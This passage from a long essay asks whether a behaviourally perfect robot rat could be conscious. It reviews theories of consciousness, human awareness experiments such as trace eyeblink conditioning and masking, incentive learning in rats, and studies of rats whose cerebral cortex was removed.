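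The loss also affects another of Shanahan's examples, in which someone tortures the simulated Tononi and then restores the biological one with the new memories. The restored Tononi would surely complain. He would find it hard to believe that he had felt nothing, although Shanahan allows that he could insist his memory was deceiving him. Now suppose experimenters shock an emulated rat in a corridor and transfer the resulting changes to the living rat's brain. The living rat will avoid the corridor, but it won't claim to remember pain. Its avoidance requires only that the transferred changes make the corridor frightening now.

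How much this matters depends on the kind of robot rat. The argument from talk applies to a copy that speaks because of the same inner causes as the original. Carlsmith would find it much more impressive if machines that had never heard of consciousness invented a word for it and became confused about it in the ways we do. The argument was never strong for a lookup table, which could say it was in pain only because somebody had put the words there, or for a network trained to imitate people, which could have learned the words from them. Losing the argument because rats can't talk therefore matters little for these two systems. The loss is serious for an emulated rat, because an emulated human has the same inner causes as a person and speaks because of them.

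Part of the argument still applies to rats indirectly. If human talk about experience is evidence that experience affects behaviour in people, and if rats and people inherited experience from the same ancestor, then experience probably affects behaviour in rats. It would then be strange if the emulated rat had a copy of every relevant cause in the brain but lacked the experience. But this reasoning assumes that rats are conscious. It also assumes that the organisation the emulation copies is what produces experience, which biological naturalists deny.

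*Quanta and Qualia* (2016) argues, without relying on speech, that experience has effects because what we experience is so well suited to keeping us alive. If experience had no effects, we could escape from a tiger just as well while conscious of nothing, or only of how many particles of a certain kind our kneecaps contain, yet we are conscious of the tiger. Unpleasant experiences also tend to go with harmful things and pleasant ones with useful things, which would be a strange coincidence if the feelings did nothing. The same match may exist in rats, though the evidence for it comes mainly from what people report. The argument also counts only against epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects, because even if pain helps us avoid fire, a robot might avoid fire without it.

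### What theories of consciousness imply

None of these arguments relies on a scientific theory of consciousness. The theories conflict, and if a robot rat lacked experience, they would explain the lack differently.

In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, such as those for memory, planning and movement. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the creature has another state that represents it, for example when a rat in some way represents its own fear. Both are usually functionalist, because broadcasting and representing are things that a system does. Integrated information theory is not functionalist, because two systems that do the same things can differ in Φ, its measure of integrated information. Tononi and Koch describe a small system with feedback between its parts and a larger one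 without feedback that does the same job. Only the system with feedback has any integrated information.

*Consciousness without biology*, by Dung, separates several positions that share the label "biological view". On one, consciousness requires the right material, such as carbon-based cells. On another, it requires certain detailed biological functions, which might include metabolism or the synchronised activity of large parts of the brain. Other views never mention biology but require physical features that living things have and ordinary computers lack.

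| | Lookup-table rat | Network rat | Emulated rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Not conscious. It has one search process and nothing to broadcast to. | Conscious only if training has produced a workspace. | Conscious if real rats have a workspace, since the emulation copies it. |
| Higher-order | Not conscious. No state in it represents another of its states. | Conscious only if it represents its own states in the right way. | Conscious if real rats represent their own states in the right way. |
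| Integrated information | Not conscious on an ordinary computer, because each part depends on only a few others. | Not conscious on an ordinary computer. Possibly conscious on hardware with dense physical feedback. | Not conscious on an ordinary computer. Probably conscious on hardware connected like a brain. |
| Biological | Not conscious. It is not alive and has no biological functions. | Not conscious, because an artificial network copies neither the cells nor their detailed functions. | Not conscious if living material is necessary. Possibly conscious if only functions matter and the emulation has them. |

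All four kinds of theory count the lookup table as unconscious, but nobody could build it. Whether the emulated rat counts as conscious depends on the theory and in some cases on the hardware. Higher-order theories also leave it uncertain whether real rats are conscious. The odour experiments suggest that rats can assess the strength of their own memories, but nobody knows whether that is the kind of self-representation these theories require.

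The network rat matters most, because something like it may be possible to build. Dung says it is relatively uncontroversial that the laws of nature allow AI systems that behave just as humans do, provided that "behaviour" doesn't include every detail of the body's physiology. If so, they presumably also allow systems that behave just as rats do. According to integrated information theory, an ordinary computer running the network would be unconscious even if it passed every test, and most biological views imply the same.

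On global workspace theory, the answer depends on whether a network could be trained to forage, fight and care for pups, and to combine all this flexibly, without a central broadcast. If the broadcast is necessary, training a network to pass every test would also make it conscious. But many separate mechanisms might be enough, in which case a network could pass without being conscious. No network can yet pass the whole range of tests, so nobody can look inside one to find out.

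### Does adaptive behaviour require experience?

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* that zombies are impossible because some kinds of adaptive behaviour require experience.

They begin with an organism that has to stay alive. Let I be the situations it may face, E_I everything its body could do in them, and O the part of E_I that would keep it alive. A policy π is a constraint on what the organism does, and E_π is everything the constraint allows. The policy is correct if

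E_I ∩ E_π = O,

which means that following it leaves exactly the actions that keep the organism alive. Several policies may fit everything that has happened to an animal so far. Bennett and colleagues argue that the one that allows the most, while still fitting, is the most likely to go on working in new situations.

To find good policies, an animal has to distinguish what it has caused from what it has only observed. In an example from Bennett and colleagues, Bob has noticed that Alice wears a raincoat only when it rains. If Bob wanted rain and couldn't make this distinction, he might force her to put the coat on. Let *obs* be the statement that Alice has put on a raincoat, and *int* the fuller statement that she is wearing it because of something Bob did. The difference between them, written *int* − *obs*, identifies Bob as the cause. An animal that learns what all its own interventions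 have in common has what Bennett and colleagues call a first-order self. A housefly needs one to tell whether it has moved or its surroundings have. They think experience begins at about this level, so a rat would be well above it.

Their argument then has five steps:

1. An organism that keeps itself alive must be attracted to some states and repelled by others.
2. To adapt efficiently, it must learn what causes those states, including what it causes itself.
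3. An organism that has learned this has a first-order self.
4. There is something it is like to be an organism with a first-order self.
5. So nothing could adapt in this way without being conscious.

The fourth step is the weakest. The formula *int* − *obs* describes a difference between two pieces of information, which a simple robot can detect. A robot vacuum cleaner can compare its wheel rotation with its sensor readings to determine whether it has moved or something has moved in front of it, but few people would conclude that it has experiences.

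Bennett and colleagues would probably reply that the vacuum cleaner has no drives of its own. They argue that every goal in a living thing develops from the attractions and aversions of cells trying to survive, while computers have only abstractions that people have cut off from those origins. But if that makes the difference, consciousness comes from being a certain kind of living thing, not from the ability to adapt. A robot that isn't alive could still adapt as well as a rat.

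They make what they call a "bold claim", that information processing in living bodies necessarily has a felt quality. Here "experience" means a body's exploration of itself and its surroundings, which they acknowledge is not the usual meaning. They argue that experience in the usual sense can't exist without this exploration. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that exploration is enough to produce experience in the usual sense, and the fourth step depends on its being enough.

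Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about machines in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*. They start with early animals that only reacted, moving away from harmful things and towards food. Much later, mammals became able to imagine what might happen next, partly using the same circuits that process what is really happening. This is why people often close their eyes to picture something clearly.

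If a rat's brain uses the same circuits to imagine a cat as to respond to one, planning a trip might set off its reaction to a real cat, and the rat would be exhausted by threats it had only imagined. Sritriratanarak and Garcia therefore think that mammals needed a switch that suppresses automatic reactions while the brain is imagining. To use the switch correctly, the brain has to mark some of its contents as real and present and others as imagined. They call this ability experiential awareness and conclude that reasoning mammals could not do without it. A machine designed with no inherited reactions, or with separate circuits for imagining, wouldn't need the switch, so they conclude that it could be as intelligent as we like without experiential awareness.

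The evolutionary story is plausible, but the robot rat could be built differently. It would still need a rat's automatic reactions, because it has to freeze and flee when a rat would. However, its designers could keep the circuits for those reactions separate from its planning circuits, which evolution may not have been able to do.

The weakest premise is that a machine without the switch would lack experiential awareness. Sritriratanarak and Garcia define this awareness as the ability to identify a here and now, to distinguish the present from the past and to include oneself in one's model of the present. The planning machine in their mathematics seems to be aware by this definition even before they add the switch, because it stores past percepts separately, builds a model of the present world that includes itself, and keeps that model apart from the future states it is considering.

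A robot rat has to run from the cat in front of it and not from a cat it is only planning to avoid, so it is hard to see how it could plan without keeping track of which is which. Sritriratanarak and Garcia explicitly take no position on whether keeping track feels like anything, although they go on to say that engineers can build zombies of any level of intelligence.

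## Which rat abilities depend on consciousness in humans?

Theories of consciousness conflict over rats and robots partly because neither can tell us what it experiences. People can, at least roughly, so experimenters can compare what people do when they report perceiving something with what they do when they report not perceiving it. If people can learn something about a sound only when they hear it consciously, and rats can learn the same thing, that is some reason to think that rats hear it consciously too. It also identifies an ability that consciousness might help a rat exercise.

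### Blindsight

Blindsight is the classic case of acting on something without reported awareness. It can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, describe people with this damage who say they are blind in one region of their visual field, but who do better than chance when made to choose between fixed answers about something shown there. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who had lost this part of the cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, although he said he could see nothing. So a rat's skill at avoiding obstacles is poor evidence that it consciously sees them.

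People with blindsight rarely use the visual information unprompted. Experimenters usually have to persuade them to guess, because people who think they see nothing have no reason to try. The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that their vision is unconscious. He argues that they have very poor conscious vision, and deny seeing because the experience is so unlike ordinary sight. Most experiments described below have a similar weakness, because their results depend on what people count as being aware of something.

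In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for blindsight in macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex. The monkeys learned to indicate where a stimulus was in one task, and whether there was a stimulus at all in another. As in people, the damage affected the two tasks differently. But Crump and Birch point out that a sceptic can treat the monkey's answer in the second task as another trained movement, which unconscious information might guide. The experiment therefore can't establish that monkeys are conscious unless we already accept that the monkey is reporting an experience, so researchers have to start with people.

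People can do a lot without reported awareness. Experimenters often use masking, flashing a picture for a few hundredths of a second and then showing a pattern that stops people noticing the picture. Crump and Birch mention that a masked stop signal can make people hold back a movement. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, adds driving while sleepwalking and the precise hand movements people use to grasp things.

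Dung concludes that an ability is good evidence of consciousness in an animal only if people never use it unconsciously. If people sometimes do, they have an unconscious mechanism for it, and the animal might have only that mechanism. This standard is demanding because one convincing case of unconscious performance disqualifies an ability.

### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, relies on a weaker connection. According to his facilitation hypothesis, perceiving a stimulus consciously "facilitates, relative to unconscious perception, a cluster of cognitive abilities" for dealing with it, when everything else is equal, including the stimulus and the difficulty of the task. Facilitating an ability means making it easier, for example faster or more reliable, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that the ability requires consciousness. Dung thinks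 his own standard can accommodate this. If people reach a certain speed or accuracy only when they perceive something consciously, researchers should look for that speed or accuracy in animals.

Birch proposes three candidates for the cluster:

- trace conditioning, in which the learner connects two events with a gap between them
- rapid reversal learning, in which the learner quickly adjusts when a rule changes to its opposite
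- cross-modal learning, in which the learner connects information from different senses, such as a smell and a sound

Birch wants a cluster of abilities because a critic can always say that another species manages any single one unconsciously. If the abilities depend on consciousness, they should appear and disappear together, so masking a stimulus should prevent all three in the same animal while leaving simpler kinds of learning intact. That pattern would also help show that the mask had worked, which an animal can't report. Birch compares the abilities to symptoms of a disease, which are better evidence when more of them occur together but never guarantee the diagnosis.

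The closest experiment Dung describes, by Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021), used people and rhesus monkeys. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, then a target appeared on the other, and the subject had to look at the target as fast as possible. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species learned to look away from it and found the target faster. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, it slowed them down, presumably because it drew their attention to the wrong side before they could correct for it. The people reported seeing the long cues but not the short ones. Dung calls the study unique in finding opposite effects in an animal that match conscious and unconscious perception in people. Crump and Birch caution that the researchers ruled out other explanations only in the people, so the conclusion about monkeys depends on their brains working much like human brains.

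It is also hard to stop people from seeing a picture without changing anything else. A mask that hides the picture may also weaken the brain's response to it. If people then fail to learn, the cause could be the weaker response and not the missing experience. Crump and Birch raise a related problem about attention, since people may fail to see a masked picture because they attended to it less. So if people learn better from pictures they see, that is evidence that something associated with consciousness helps them learn, but it might not be the experience itself.

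### A tone, a silence and a puff of air

Trace conditioning has the longest experimental record of Birch's three abilities. A person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in the eye, which makes them blink. After enough repetitions, they blink at the tone, before the puff arrives. In delay conditioning the tone is still sounding when the puff comes, while in trace conditioning it stops half a second or a second before the puff.

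Robert Clark and Larry Squire published the best-known study in 1998. They tested four patients with severe amnesia and 48 people without it. Everyone heard two sounds. One predicted the puff and the other never did, and a questionnaire afterwards showed who had noticed this. The measure of learning was

D = (percentage of blinks after the predictive sound) − (percentage of blinks after the other sound).

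A person who blinked after 60% of the predictive sounds and 25% of the others would have D = 35. Someone who blinked often, regardless of the sound, would score about zero.

Without a gap, people learned whether or not they had noticed the relation between the sounds and the puff, and so did the amnesic patients. With a gap, only people who had noticed the relation learned. Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* shows the trace groups' results over 120 trials. Seven of the people without amnesia were aware of the relation and seven weren't. The two researchers concluded that "trace conditioning requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge", as quoted in *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*.

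With groups this small, some other difference between the aware and unaware people could explain the result. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, Clark and Squire therefore tried to control awareness directly. They told some people beforehand how the tone and the puff were related, and gave others an absorbing second task to keep them from noticing. The distracted people still learned when the tone and the puff overlapped, but not when a silence separated them.

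A later experiment by Clark, Joseph Manns and Squire is more ingenious because it doesn't require sorting people into aware and unaware. A puff followed the tone on about half the trials, in an irregular order. After several tones without a puff, people expected that one was due (the gambler's fallacy). An automatic mechanism that merely links the tone to the puff should make them blink less at that point, because every tone without a puff weakens the link. In trace conditioning, where there is a gap between the tone and the puff, people blinked most when they consciously expected a puff most. In delay conditioning, which has no gap, they blinked most after a run of trials with puffs, when they expected another least.

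The unaware people in these experiments presumably heard the tone and felt the puff, but didn't realise that one predicted the other. A rat that learns across a gap is therefore most like a person who consciously knows that the puff follows the tone. Birch's hypothesis is instead about whether a person consciously perceives the stimulus at all. Saying that the rat consciously knows the relation is a stronger claim than saying that it consciously hears the tone, so it needs more support.

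The amnesic patients were conscious and could hear the tone, but they couldn't learn across the gap. So consciousness is not enough for trace conditioning, and an animal that fails at it may still have experiences.

### Does learning without a gap need awareness too?

Other laboratories have often found different results. Knuttinen and colleagues (2001) confirmed that people need awareness to learn across a gap, but found that awareness also helped when there was no gap. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure in which only people who had noticed the relation learned, with or without a gap.

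Clark and his colleagues suspected that having two sounds made the task complicated enough to involve conscious memory. In 2001 they repeated the experiment with a single tone and 20 people in each condition. The correlation between awareness and learning was 0.49 with a gap and −0.13 without one. Because the samples are small, the difference between these correlations is only borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.05 on a standard test.

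Lovibond and colleagues, in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, used a single tone with 166 students. They disguised the relation between the tone and the puff, because such a simple relation is easy to notice. They told the students that the experiment was about hearing, and asked them to match the loudness of each tone to one of several spoken letters. Some puffs came without a tone, and on some trials nothing happened. In both conditions the puff came 1.25 seconds after the tone began, but in one the tone continued until the puff ended, and in the other it lasted a quarter of a second.

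The researchers classified 114 students as aware of the relation and 52 as unaware. The aware students learned better, and their advantage did not depend on whether there was a gap. The unaware students showed a slight tendency to blink after the tone, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The tendency was weaker under a stricter definition of unaware, which the researchers took to mean that they had misclassified a few aware students as unaware. That may be right, but only 37 students met the stricter definition, too few to rule out a small amount of unconscious learning.

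Awareness might accompany learning without causing it. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, tested this by varying what they told people about the experiment. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, did two tasks at once, one with coloured shapes and one with tones and puffs of air. For three groups, one shape always came just before the puff, with no gap. The researchers told one of these groups which shape it was, another only that the two tasks were related, and the third nothing. In the fourth group, the shapes predicted nothing.

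All 20 fully informed students knew the relation afterwards, as did 16 of those given the hint and nine of those given no information. From the first block of trials, the informed group blinked more after the right shape. The uninformed group did no better than the group that had nothing to learn, even though the students had to attend to every shape to do their task.

This is good evidence that telling people about a puff makes them blink before it, but weaker evidence about how people learn from experience, because the informed students might have blinked on purpose. Weidemann and colleagues discarded unusually early and strong blinks, a common way to remove deliberate ones. However, *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* reports that voluntary blinks can have much the same timing as conditioned ones, and describes the role of deliberate blinking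 as unsolved.

If these critics are right, people need consciousness even for delay conditioning, the simpler kind of learning, which Clark and Squire thought could happen without it. Birch observes that this would not threaten the claim that trace conditioning requires consciousness. But it would remove the contrast between the two that made the gap between stimuli seem significant.

A more damaging challenge is that some forms of trace conditioning may not require consciousness. *Fishnition* cites evidence that people can learn to link two stimuli across a gap in time when a mask hides the first, and that patients in a vegetative state can also learn across a gap. Dung also reports that some forms of trace conditioning occur in subjects that most researchers assume to be unconscious. By his standard, those forms are weak evidence of experience in an animal.

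Birch would reply by distinguishing partial trace conditioning from full trace conditioning, since only the full kind has been proposed to be linked with consciousness. In partial trace conditioning, an animal connects two events across a gap but doesn't learn how long the gap is. In full trace conditioning, it also times its response correctly, as Clark and Squire's subjects had to do by blinking just before the puff.

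### Rats can learn across the gap

Rats can learn to blink before a puff of air that follows a silent gap. Knuttinen and colleagues report that rats need the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, to do this when the gap is 250 milliseconds. Rabbits need it when the gap is 500 milliseconds, and people with amnesia from damage in the same region can't learn across a gap either. This makes it more likely that rats and people use the same mechanism.

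In *Temporal encoding in trace conditioning*, Cole, Barnet and Miller (1995) tested whether rats also learn how long a gap lasts. Some rats received a shock as soon as signal A ended, and others received it five seconds later. On separate trials, the rats also learned that a second signal, B, followed A. Rats in the five-second group showed less fear of A than the other rats did, as one would expect if the gap had weakened the association, but they showed more fear of B.

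The result makes sense if the rats combined the two intervals. They had learned that B comes after A and that the shock comes five seconds after A, so B occurs just before the shock is due. If they had stored only the strength of the association between A and the shock, a weak association should have made them less afraid of B, not more. Cole and colleagues concluded that what rats learn includes when events happen.

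So rats probably have the full kind of trace conditioning, although this experiment measured fear, not well-timed blinks. If the human results hold up, which is the main uncertainty, they support the view that rats are conscious of what they are learning.

### Reversals and connections between the senses

Birch's evidence about reversals comes from Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea (2018). They showed people arrowheads that pointed left or right, followed by a target on one side of the screen. People responded faster on the side the arrowheads pointed to, even when a mask hid the arrowheads. When the arrowheads were visible, people also learned whether the target tended to appear on that side or the other, and adjusted within a block of 100 trials when the researchers reversed the rule. When the mask hid the arrowheads, people didn't adjust to the reversal or to the arrowheads becoming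 less reliable.

Birch notes that this doesn't rule out slow unconscious learning over thousands of trials. The important ability is therefore adapting quickly to change, which rats do well. If experimenters repeatedly swap which of two options is rewarded, rats get better at switching with each reversal, as though they had learned that the rule is likely to change. Pigeons, goldfish and octopuses improve in the same way. Anyone who thinks goldfish are unconscious has to explain how they do this without conscious experience when people apparently don't.

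The evidence that cross-modal learning depends on consciousness is weaker. When people hear one syllable while watching lips pronounce another, they often hear something in between (the McGurk effect). Palmer and Ramsey found in 2012 that the effect vanished when they kept people from consciously seeing the lips. But in 2018 Scott and colleagues reported that people could learn to connect spoken names with pictures when they were aware of neither. The researchers excluded people who said they had heard a name. Birch suspects that some of the remaining participants consciously heard a noise without recognising it as a name, and he calls the evidence inconclusive.

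Boyer Winters and James Reid reported in 2010 that rats could recognise by sight an object they had explored only by touch. It is hard to say what this implies about rats until researchers know which kinds of learning across the senses depend on consciousness in people.

### Can people work for rewards that unseen cues predict?

A laboratory rat's most familiar skill is pressing a lever for food when a light comes on. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn something similar from cues they couldn't see. The researchers flashed abstract symbols between masking patterns, and after each symbol people chose whether to press a button. Pressing won money after some symbols and lost money after others, while not pressing was safe. People who couldn't tell the masked symbols apart still learned to press more often after the winning ones.

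Lina Skora and colleagues re-examined this claim in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2021), with stricter checks on whether people had seen the symbols. People learned when they could see the symbols but showed no convincing sign of learning when they couldn't. The difference may arise because visibility varies from trial to trial. A person who glimpses one symbol in ten might learn from those glimpses, yet do no better than chance on a short test of whether the symbols are visible.

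If Skora and colleagues are right, people need to be conscious of a cue to learn which action it makes worthwhile, a kind of learning rats do all the time. But Birch mentions that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid something harmful even after it has been surgically disconnected from the brain. Unless the spinal cord is conscious by itself, some learning from consequences happens without consciousness. People may also fail to learn from a masked symbol because it is faint, rather than because they aren't conscious of it.

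### How rats learn what a food is worth

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, psychologists who study how animals pursue goals, linked consciousness to rats in a different way, using evidence from incentive learning. Incentive learning is how an animal finds out how much a food or drink is worth to it in a particular bodily state.

In one version of the experiment, rats that are not hungry learn to press a lever for a new kind of food. The experimenters then remove the lever and let some of the rats eat the food while hungry. The other rats also go hungry but don't get this food. Finally, the experimenters test all the rats with the lever while they are hungry. Pressing it produces nothing, so the rats can't learn during the test how good the food is when they are hungry.

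Hungry rats pressed harder only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. Likewise, rats that learned to press while hungry kept pressing when full unless they had tried the food when full. Experiments with thirst and drinks gave similar results. A change in the body doesn't seem to directly alter how much a rat values a goal, and the rat has to consume the food or drink in its new state to learn its value.

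Dickinson illustrates the idea with a story about himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon and then became ill after drinking too much wine. The next day he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He did not discover that it now disgusted him until he tasted it, and after that he stopped wanting it.

He and Balleine infer that feelings connect two systems in the brain. One system registers what the body needs and produces reactions to food, such as pleasure or disgust. The other plans using what the animal knows about the results of its actions, but has no direct access to the body's needs. When the animal eats, it feels pleasure, and the planning system can then treat the food as a goal worth pursuing. On this account, a rat without that pleasure could be hungry and know how to get food but have no reason to act.

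Another experiment that the two published with C. Garner in 1995 seems to support this. Rats learned to work for a food or drink and then became ill after having it. Some were later given ondansetron, a drug that reduces nausea, before tasting it again, and these rats were less inclined to stop working for it. The obvious explanation is that they tasted it without feeling sick and so didn't learn that it had become unpleasant.

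A rival account explains the same results without feelings. Suppose the brain stores a number v for the value of a food and changes it only when the animal eats:

v ← v + 0.5(s − v)

Here s is a signal that combines the taste with the body's present need. Suppose s is 1 when the rat is full and 5 when it is hungry. A rat that has eaten the food only when full has v = 1. Becoming hungry doesn't change v, so the rat doesn't press harder. Eating one piece while hungry raises v to 3, and a second piece raises it to 4, so the rat then presses harder. Ondansetron would work by weakening the signal that follows illness. The calculation doesn't require the rat to feel s.

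Some evidence from human studies supports the rival account. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger reported in 2005 that thirsty people drank more after being shown happy faces masked by another image, although they said they felt no different. The brain's evaluation of a drink can apparently change without a noticeable feeling.

Incentive learning therefore shows that a rat has to sample a food to revise its value, but not that the rat has to enjoy the food. To apply the method that Birch and others use, researchers would have to get people to taste a food in a new bodily state without any pleasure or disgust, then test whether their plans changed. That is much harder to arrange than hiding a symbol with a visual mask.

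### Unlimited associative learning

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that one ability, unlimited associative learning, requires many of the features people associate with consciousness. It combines several of the abilities already described. An animal has it if it can learn new combinations of features and new sequences of actions, connect events separated in time, build on what it has already learned, and change the value it gives to something.

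"Unlimited" means that the animal could not learn everything it is capable of learning in one lifetime. If it can distinguish 20 features, such as a colour or a smell, there are 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, possible combinations. Evolution could not provide a separate inborn response to each. A rat easily learns that a particular smell in a particular place means food, even though neither does on its own.

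Ginsburg and Jablonka begin with features of consciousness that researchers with different theories tend to agree on, such as combining separate properties into one object, attending to some things rather than others, holding information over time, finding things good or bad, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that an animal's nervous system needs all of these features, working together, to learn in an unlimited way, so if we observe such learning, we can infer the features. They borrowed this strategy from the theoretical biologist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life by looking for a trait that only a complete living system would have.

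They find this kind of learning in most vertebrates, in some arthropods such as insects, and in octopuses and their relatives. Rats easily qualify. An animal that doesn't qualify might still be conscious, because the ability is a marker of consciousness rather than its definition.

They offer unlimited learning as a marker of consciousness only in living animals, because their argument depends on how evolution built nervous systems. They think this learning evolved through the same processes that make an animal conscious. An engineer can use other processes, so a machine might have unlimited learning without being conscious. Even for animals, the argument assumes that having all the listed features together is enough for experience, and critics of functionalism will not accept that without further reason.

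### What another design could do

An engineer could build each of the abilities Birch lists into a robot with simple parts. To learn across the gap between a tone and a puff of air, the robot could have ten timers that start when the tone stops, each with a different delay. When the puff arrives, the robot strengthens the connection from the timer that has just fired to its blinking mechanism. After a few repetitions it blinks at the right moment, so it has even the full kind of trace conditioning.

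Rapid reversal is also easy. Suppose one of two levers always gives food. The robot stores an estimate V for each lever and after every trial applies the rule

V ← V + 0.2(r − V),

where r is 1 for the lever that would have paid and 0 for the other. If lever A has always paid, its estimate is close to 1 and the estimate for B is close to 0. The experimenters then swap the levers. After three trials the estimates are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, so the robot still prefers A. After four they are 0.41 and 0.59, and it switches. Connecting the senses takes no more than a memory in which the robot records a smell and a sound together.

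According to Birch, opponents of insect consciousness often point out that we could build a robot that does what the insect does. Few people would think such a robot was conscious, but Dung doesn't think this counts for much against tests on animals, because an ingenious enough designer can make a machine pass almost any test. Rats, unlike robots, share ancestors with people and have similar brains, so an ability that depends on consciousness in people may well depend on it in rats.

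The human experiments therefore support a conclusion about brains like ours. If people need awareness to learn across a gap, this may be because a human brain has no other way to keep a tone available after it stops. A computer, by contrast, can store the time the tone stopped and retrieve it a second or a year later.

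## What can rats still do without a cerebral cortex?

Some experiments on rats went much further than masking or distraction, which keep a volunteer from noticing one thing for a moment. Scientists removed the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which most theorists believe produces conscious experience, and then observed what the animals could still do. If a rat without a cortex felt nothing but kept living as rats do, it would be a real counterpart of the robot rat. We could observe its abilities, but we would still have to establish that it felt nothing.

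The philosopher Derek Shiller (2022) reviewed these experiments, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* ("Decorticate" means without a cortex.) He found that removing the cortex had far milder effects than he had expected. He was wary of the results because they surprised him and because neuroscientists now seldom discuss them, but he had never seen anyone challenge them.

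The operation is drastic. It reduces a rat's brain by about 40%, including the later shrinkage of other regions. The human cortex is a larger share still, around 75% of the brain's mass according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*

### What survives the operation

Rats that have lost nearly all of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, still eat, groom, swim, fight and find their way around. They also sleep and wake on a daily cycle. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists these abilities but adds that the rats often do things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

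The first losses Shiller lists are small. Rats without a cortex have poor control of their tongues and jaws, groom in different postures and use their forepaws more when swimming. Mothers look after their pups less well. The rats also don't hoard food, and they have trouble with complicated tasks and with reasoning abstractly about locations. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, put more weight on such losses, reporting that these rats are severely impaired at complex visual and spatial tasks and easily get trapped on platforms. Such impairments might kill a rat in a sewer even if it could survive in a familiar cage.

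Decorticate rats can also learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by the psychologist David Oakley in which rats that had lost 98.8% of the neocortex learned to run through an apparatus with two doors for food, and needed no more trials than intact rats. Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw found that decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid a source of electric shocks. Intact rats also buried the source in sawdust, but the decorticate rats did not. Whishaw suggested that they might simply have been too clumsy.

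Kolb and Whishaw reported in 1981 that rats had similar losses whether they were decorticated in infancy or as adults. Early reorganisation therefore can't be the main reason that rats can still do so much without a cortex, although young brains can reorganise themselves after damage and might develop substitutes for the cortex elsewhere.

Rats can also mate without a cortex, though the behaviour is weaker. In *Neonatal decortication and adult female sexual behavior*, Carter, Witt and colleagues (1982) removed the cortex from newborn females and tested them as adults for lordosis, the arched posture in which a receptive female allows a male to mate. After six days of a low dose of the hormone oestradiol, decorticate females showed less lordosis than intact ones. Adding progesterone made lordosis much more likely, though still less likely than in intact females. Males mounted the decorticate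 females at least as often as the others. Later experiments found that decorticate males can copulate too, although the cortex had seemed more important for males because those with the largest lesions in an earlier study did not mate.

### Play

Young rats chase and wrestle one another, and often one ends up on its back with the other standing over it, which researchers call a pin. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex from newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles. When two rats without a cortex played together, they pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs did, and for less time. But they invited play as much as intact rats did, and their play was just as vigorous when measured with an electronic platform that recorded movement. When a rat without a cortex played with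 an intact one, the two pinned each other equally often.

Panksepp and colleagues also removed smaller areas of the cortex. Rats without the frontal cortex pinned as often as usual. Rats without the parietal cortex, which processes touch, pinned 65% less often. When the researchers also numbed the skin on these rats' backs, pinning stopped completely. So at least part of the loss probably came from reduced sensitivity to touch rather than reduced interest in playing.

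In *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw found that juvenile rats without a cortex attacked as often as intact juveniles and were just as likely to defend themselves, but they used adult defenses, which seldom end in a pin. In *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, Pellis, Pellis and Bell conclude that regions below the cortex produce the desire to play and the basic movements, while the cortex adapts play to the rat's age and situation. Juvenile play also seems to improve an intact rat's social skills later, a benefit that a test of young rats over one afternoon would miss.

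*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) describes an informal test that Panksepp gave sixteen graduate students. Each student watched a pair of rats for thirty minutes and had to say which one had lost its cortex at three days old and which had undergone a sham operation. Twelve students got it wrong, mostly because the decorticate rat seemed more active and more interested in its surroundings.

White treats this as evidence that emotion becomes stronger without a cortex to restrain it. The students probably noticed a real difference between the two rats and misinterpreted it. If every student had guessed, the chance of twelve or more wrong answers would have been only about 4%, or somewhat higher if several students watched the same pair. Once they knew that the livelier rat had no cortex, they could have picked it out more often than not. A decorticate rat would therefore fail the strict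 test for the robot rat, although it might well pass for an ordinary rat with someone who had never seen a decorticate rat.

### Could the midbrain be conscious?

The neuroscientist Björn Merker thinks animals without a cortex behave as if they had experiences because they do have them. In 2007 he argued that consciousness arises in the midbrain, which lies beneath the cortex and evolved much earlier. According to Birch, Merker gives a special role to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines information from the senses and turns an animal towards things that matter to it. On this theory, the cortex supplies much of the detail of human experience, but an animal can have simple experiences without it.

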